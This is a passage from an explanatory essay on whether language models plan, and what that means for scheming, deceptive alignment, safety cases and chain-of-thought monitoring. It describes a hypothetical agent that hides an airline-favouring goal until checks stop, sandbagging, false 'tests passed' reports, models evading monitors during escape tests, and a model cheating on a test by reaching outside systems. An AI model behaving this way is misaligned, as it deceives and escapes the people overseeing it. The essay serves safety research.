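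Much of this dispute goes away if we separate making a plan from carrying it out. A model that follows a user's list is carrying out someone else's plan, while a model that wrote the list itself made the plan, or at least wrote one down. The test of control would show whether it is also acting on that plan. If it is, and a researcher replaces a later step on the list, the model should carry out the new step.

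## Which kind of planning matters for deception and long-term aims

Anyone who reads a coding agent's to-do list can see what it plans to do next. AI safety researchers worry more about plans that would fail if people knew about them. For example, a company might let a language model book its staff's flights. The developers wanted the model to find the best flights, but training gave it the aim of sending as much money as possible to one airline. If it booked that airline every time, someone would notice and retrain it. So it would book honestly for months and start to favour the airline only once the company had stopped checking.

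This imaginary agent is scheming. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that differ from those the developers intended. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word more narrowly, for an AI that performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The travel agent would fit this narrower definition if it had behaved well in training to get control of the travel budget.

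### Waiting for training to end

The best-known argument that training could produce such an agent comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They considered a network that searches for whatever scores well on its own objective. They call the result deceptive alignment and illustrate it with a grid of nine squares. The trainers want the agent to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent will make five runs, and the trainers can modify it only after the first two.

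If the agent goes to B on the first run, the trainers change its objective and it goes to A on the other four, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, the trainers don't change its objective, and it can reach B on the remaining three. An agent whose objective is to reach B therefore does better by going to A first.

The deception depends on each of the example's assumptions about the agent. The agent would go straight to B if it cared only about the current run, or if it didn't know that going to B leads to modification. If the trainers could modify it after every run, going to B would never be safe, so it would gain nothing by waiting. Hubinger and colleagues therefore require that the agent have an objective that extends across the changes made in training, understand something of what the training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end.

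Carlsmith lists similar conditions. The model must know that it is a model in training and what the training rewards, which he calls situational awareness. It must care about what happens after the "episode", the stretch of time over which training pushes it to get results. Finally, it must try to do well in training because it expects this to bring power later.

He is concerned mainly because a very wide variety of goals could lead to scheming. An agent that wanted to enrich an airline and one that wanted to fill the world with statues would both have a reason to do well in training, whereas the goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific. But there are also reasons to expect training to work against scheming. Until a model understands its situation, training penalises long-range goals whenever they reduce its reward. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which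 could make performance worse. And training may keep changing the model's goals however well it performs, in which case good behaviour wouldn't protect them.

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat better than humans, trained by the standard methods of 2023. He describes this as a gut estimate. It assumes that the model makes and carries out plans using a model of the world, so it can't be used to show whether any particular network does so.

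### What a rhyme has in common with a scheme

| What scheming requires | Closest criterion for planning | What a planned rhyme shows |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that reaches beyond the present task | Commitment: the goal controls what the system does and survives changes of circumstance | Very little, since the goal lasts for one line |
| Knowledge of its situation | A transition model that includes the people overseeing the system | Nothing |
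| Choosing present behaviour for its later effects | Backward planning, and a comparison of alternatives when the choice has a cost | Something, if the ending shapes the words before it |

A model could have the same secret aim for months without retaining it between sessions, if its weights produce the aim afresh each time. The travel agent, for example, could arrive at the same preference for an airline in every session. So the failures at Hangman, where models couldn't retain a secret word for four turns, don't rule out long-term aims. Balesni and colleagues think that the most worrying forms of scheming would probably involve goals that stay the same across interactions because the weights encode them. A researcher looking for such a goal should compare many separate sessions as well as follow one long one.

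None of the four views of planning requires a system to know its own situation. A chess network can look ahead without representing that it is a network or that anyone trained it. A schemer, however, needs a transition model that covers its overseers, to predict how they will respond to a suspicious booking. A researcher could test for such a model by changing the rules, as she would with a Blocks World planner. For example, she could tell the travel agent that the finance team now checks every booking, or none, and see whether its choices change.

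Rhyming comes closer to meeting the last requirement than the others. If a model writes "starving" because it leads to "rabbit", it has chosen a present step for its later effect. But "starving" is a good word even without the rhyme, so the model gives up nothing by choosing it. The agent in the grid gives up two visits to B, which a greedy system wouldn't do.

The Sokoban network makes moves that set it back in the short term and appears to compare routes, but it has no representation of trainers or of anything else outside the puzzle, so search isn't sufficient for scheming either. The couplet experiments are still relevant because they show that a model can look ahead without anyone asking it to or seeing it happen. Hanna and Ameisen found that simple planning of this kind increased with size in the Qwen3 models. But planning months of deception, rather than one line of verse, requires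 abilities that no experiment on couplets has tested.

### Deception out of habit

A model can deceive people without planning to. Carlsmith expects advanced models trained on careless human feedback to fake good behaviour by default, because such feedback rewards it. If the people rating a coding model prefer answers that end with "all tests passed" and rarely check, training will make the model more likely to write those words, whether or not it ran the tests. The model doesn't need to compare honesty with lying or have any aim beyond the current answer.

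The devaluation experiments on rats suggest how to tell the difference. A researcher could tell the model that the user will run the tests as soon as the answer arrives, which makes a false report useless. If the model wrote the sentence in order to win approval, it should now stop. If it writes it anyway, this looks more like a habit. (It might also have failed to work out that the lie would be discovered, so the researcher would have to check that it can.)

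Balesni and colleagues discuss a more serious case, where researchers fine-tuned a model to insert security vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions. They don't count this as scheming, because the researchers did the planning and a model can carry out such a scheme without being able to think of it. But the vulnerabilities would be just as harmful, so evidence that a model can't scheme has to come with evidence that nobody has trained it this way.

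The distinction does affect how to fix the problem. If a model makes false reports out of habit, correcting the feedback may be enough. If it makes them to serve a further aim, it may find another way to pursue that aim when false reports stop working. Habits can also be broad, though. A learned rule for telling people what they want to hear could be as general as Chapman's block-copying circuit.

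### The argument that a model can't scheme

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. For scheming, Balesni and colleagues break the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

To show that the first factor is small, an argument from inability would have to show that the model can't do "scheming reasoning", even when given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme. To scheme, the travel agent would have to realise that the finance team could stop it from enriching the airline. It would then have to decide to bide its time, to evade or disempower the team, or to change what the team wants, and act on that decision. Other arguments try to reduce the last factor by showing that the model couldn't do much damage or that safeguards would stop it.

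The usual evidence that a model can't scheme comes from tests of its abilities, but the model might do badly on purpose. Ruling this out by arguing that the model can't scheme would be circular, and Balesni and colleagues accept that they can't use that argument here. Another way is to train the model on examples of good performance and then test it on very similar tasks, where pretending to be incompetent should be difficult. This works only if the examples come from something at least as capable as the model, and it is less reliable for tasks with many steps.

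A third way is to read the model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back. Balesni and colleagues distinguish three kinds of scheming reasoning. Visible reasoning appears in the output and is easy for a monitor to recognise, obfuscated reasoning appears there in a form the monitor could miss, and hidden reasoning produces no visible text. In 2024 they thought that monitoring the output would be much harder to defend if a model was capable of obfuscated reasoning, and impossible to defend if it was capable of hidden reasoning. An argument from inability that relies on reading a model's output therefore needs evidence that the model can't do this kind of planning in its activations.

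At that time, the best publicly known agents could do tasks that took a person up to about 30 minutes, and Balesni and colleagues expected the argument to become harder to make as models improved. They also mention another kind of inability argument, based on understanding the system. Nobody needs to test whether GPT-2, an early language model, can process audio, because its design and training data show that it can't. An equally good argument that a model can't plan would be very useful, and a researcher might hope to get one by searching the model's activations for planning features and finding none.

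### What a failed search is worth

How much a failed search tells us depends on how often the search would have succeeded if there had been something to find. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model does the kind of latent planning that scheming needs. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the search finds such planning if it exists. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing

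P(plans | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose that p is 50 per cent and d is 25 per cent. The result is 0.375 / 0.875, or about 43 per cent, so the search reduced the probability by only a seventh. If planning were the only thing in doubt about the model's ability to scheme, the whole risk in the safety case would also fall by a seventh.

| Detection rate | Probability of planning after a failed search, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
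|---|---|---|
| 25% | 43% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 9% | 2% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.2% |

Nobody knows how often researchers detect planning when a model does it, but a low rate is quite plausible. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and found features for a planned word in about half of the poems. These figures aren't detection rates for planning, because nobody knows how often the model was planning in the other cases. But the researchers had an unusually large set of features to work with, and a rhyme is easier to look for than a scheme because the researcher knows which word to expect.

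Repeating a failed search with the same transcoder is of limited help because the searches aren't independent. If they were, and each had a 25 per cent chance of detecting a real plan, ten searches would all miss it only about 6 per cent of the time, and ten failures would lower the probability of a plan from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. But if there is a 40 per cent chance that the transcoder has no feature for the plan, failed searches can't lower the probability below about 29 per cent, however many prompts the researcher tries.

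Researchers could estimate the detection rate by planting plans in models and counting how many a second team finds. The planted plans would have to resemble the ones people worry about, because a tool that finds 99 per cent of planned rhymes may still be useless for finding a plan that spans many sessions and doesn't depend on any particular word.

### Monitors that read the reasoning

Developers also rely on evidence other than activations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one AI agent typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reading this text was substantially more effective in almost every setting than watching actions and final outputs alone. The travel agent's bookings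 might look normal for months, but a single line of reasoning about waiting until the checks stopped would reveal its plan.

Latent planning is a problem for monitoring a model's written reasoning because the model might never write its plan down. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's answer, it was at most a small deception, but a monitor reading the written solution would have missed it.

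Monitoring can still work when the written reasoning is incomplete. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) accepts that a model may do some reasoning in its activations on harmless tasks. A safety case can tolerate this if tests show that the model can't do the dangerous tasks without writing its reasoning down. For example, a model that plans rhymes silently could pass if it can't plan months of deception without writing. The safety case therefore depends on how much a model can work out without writing, which is changing quickly.

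Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks models could complete without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. AISI has since reported a larger jump. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model in the tests had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

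Although solving a mathematics problem isn't the same as planning, a long unwritten plan needs many unwritten steps. Evidence that models could take only a few such steps was one of the better reasons to think they couldn't scheme without writing down their reasoning.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models become better at reasoning without writing out their steps if their initial training makes them better at predicting text, or if their design changes in certain ways. Better text prediction is one of developers' main goals for that training, so they can't easily avoid this side effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collects more evidence of the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading laboratories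 to publish their figures.

Wang and colleagues also studied how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the lack of this control as a safeguard. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this unprompted.

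AISI also told models to try to get out of simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure is for a version with its safeguards switched off, and leaves out the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the result is evidence about ability, not scheming. But it suggests that monitoring actions alone is a poor substitute for reading the model's reasoning.

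Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on these tests, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The trend may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about the output that follows. This training improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It makes the written reasoning more useful, but it doesn't stop a model from also planning in its activations.

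Developers can also damage monitoring by accident. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that training a model's final answers to look good may also put some pressure on its reasoning to look good, because largely the same weights can produce both.

### A hidden goal and a hidden plan

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing, which checks a model for worrying tendencies before release, from monitoring, which takes place while people are using the model. Auditors mostly try to identify the model's goals, while monitors usually try to predict what it is about to do.

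Suppose an auditor asks the travel agent to book ten thousand trips, compares its choices with the best available flights, and finds that it favours one airline. She has found a hidden goal, or at least a hidden preference, but she doesn't know whether the agent is following a plan. It may simply pick that airline whenever the price difference is small. An agent that is waiting to get control of the budget, however, may reveal nothing in those ten thousand trips. The coding agent with a to-do list has a plan but no hidden goal.

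In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used in its training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective, and three identified it. The teams could succeed without showing that the model compared courses of action or prepared for anything in advance.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends this approach to 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering its users or being secretly loyal to a country. The models don't reveal these behaviours when asked directly. An automated investigator examined them with various sets of tools and did best with those that need no access to a model's activations. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts. Tools that read the activations sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well alone didn't make the investigator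 more successful.

These results are encouraging for anyone who can't look inside a model, but they also show that an interpretability tool can work in a demonstration without helping much in an investigation. They may not apply to schemers, because a model that plans around audits would try to behave well during one, while a model that flatters everyone will flatter an auditor too. To measure how well auditors would do against schemers, researchers would need test models that behave well when an audit seems likely.

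### Judging a model by what it does

An agent that pursues an aim for weeks, finds another way when someone blocks the first, and conceals what it is doing is dangerous whether it searches, follows a general rule or uses a mechanism nobody has named. People can recognise worrying behaviour without finding a planning feature, as in a case AISI describes. A mistake in the set-up had made a cybersecurity test impossible to pass. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's own systems, which triggered a security alert.

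This view is right about systems that have already misbehaved. Long tasks are also far more informative than couplets, because they contain real obstacles and give a model time to abandon its aim. But a schemer behaves well when it expects someone to be checking. In the first two runs on the grid, an agent that wants to reach A makes the same moves as one that is waiting to reach B, so we can't tell them apart from those runs.

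Even a model that can't recognise a test might escape detection by misbehaving very rarely. Balesni and colleagues give the example of one that takes a real opportunity only once in 10,000 times. The probability that it behaves well in 1,000 independent tests is

0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90

Over a million similar opportunities after release, the model would misbehave about 100 times. It is therefore much easier to show from behaviour that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. To show that it is safe, researchers need some evidence from inside the model, though the tools for getting it are still poor.

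Hanna and Ameisen warn against applying "planning" too broadly. Carlsmith thinks confusion about what it means for an AI to be goal-directed is one of the most likely ways for discussions of AI safety to go wrong. Readers can easily move from "the model planned a rhyme" to "the model makes plans", and then to "the model could be planning against us", without noticing that the first claim concerns seven words and the last requires a goal, knowledge of the overseers and a reason to wait. Using the word loosely can also reassure readers falsely, because a finding that a small model improvises its couplets is almost no evidence about whether a large one could deceive an auditor.

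### What each mistake costs

If people wrongly conclude that a model is scheming, they may withdraw a useful system or spend months looking for a secret aim when careless feedback caused the behavior. They may also take the next warning less seriously. If they wrongly conclude that a model can't scheme, they may remove the safeguards that would have caught scheming and give the model access to money, code or the training of its successors.

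How much evidence is enough depends on what people intend to do with it. Suppose that monitoring the travel agent costs £1 million a year, and that a successful scheme would cost the company £100 million. If a search with a 25 per cent detection rate finds nothing, there is still a 43 per cent chance that the agent can scheme. If it can, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it would try this year, and a 50 per cent chance that an unmonitored attempt would succeed. The overall risk is then about 2 per cent, for an expected loss of just over £2 million, so a monitor that stops half of such schemes roughly pays for itself. With a detection rate of 90 per cent, the expected loss would be less than £500,000, and the company could reasonably go without the monitor.

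The numbers are invented, and the calculation only makes sense for a loss the company could survive. If an agent could do irreversible damage, a search that found nothing would have to be far more reliable before it justified switching off the monitor. The company needs much less evidence to keep the monitor on, and it can do so without deciding whether the agent plans.
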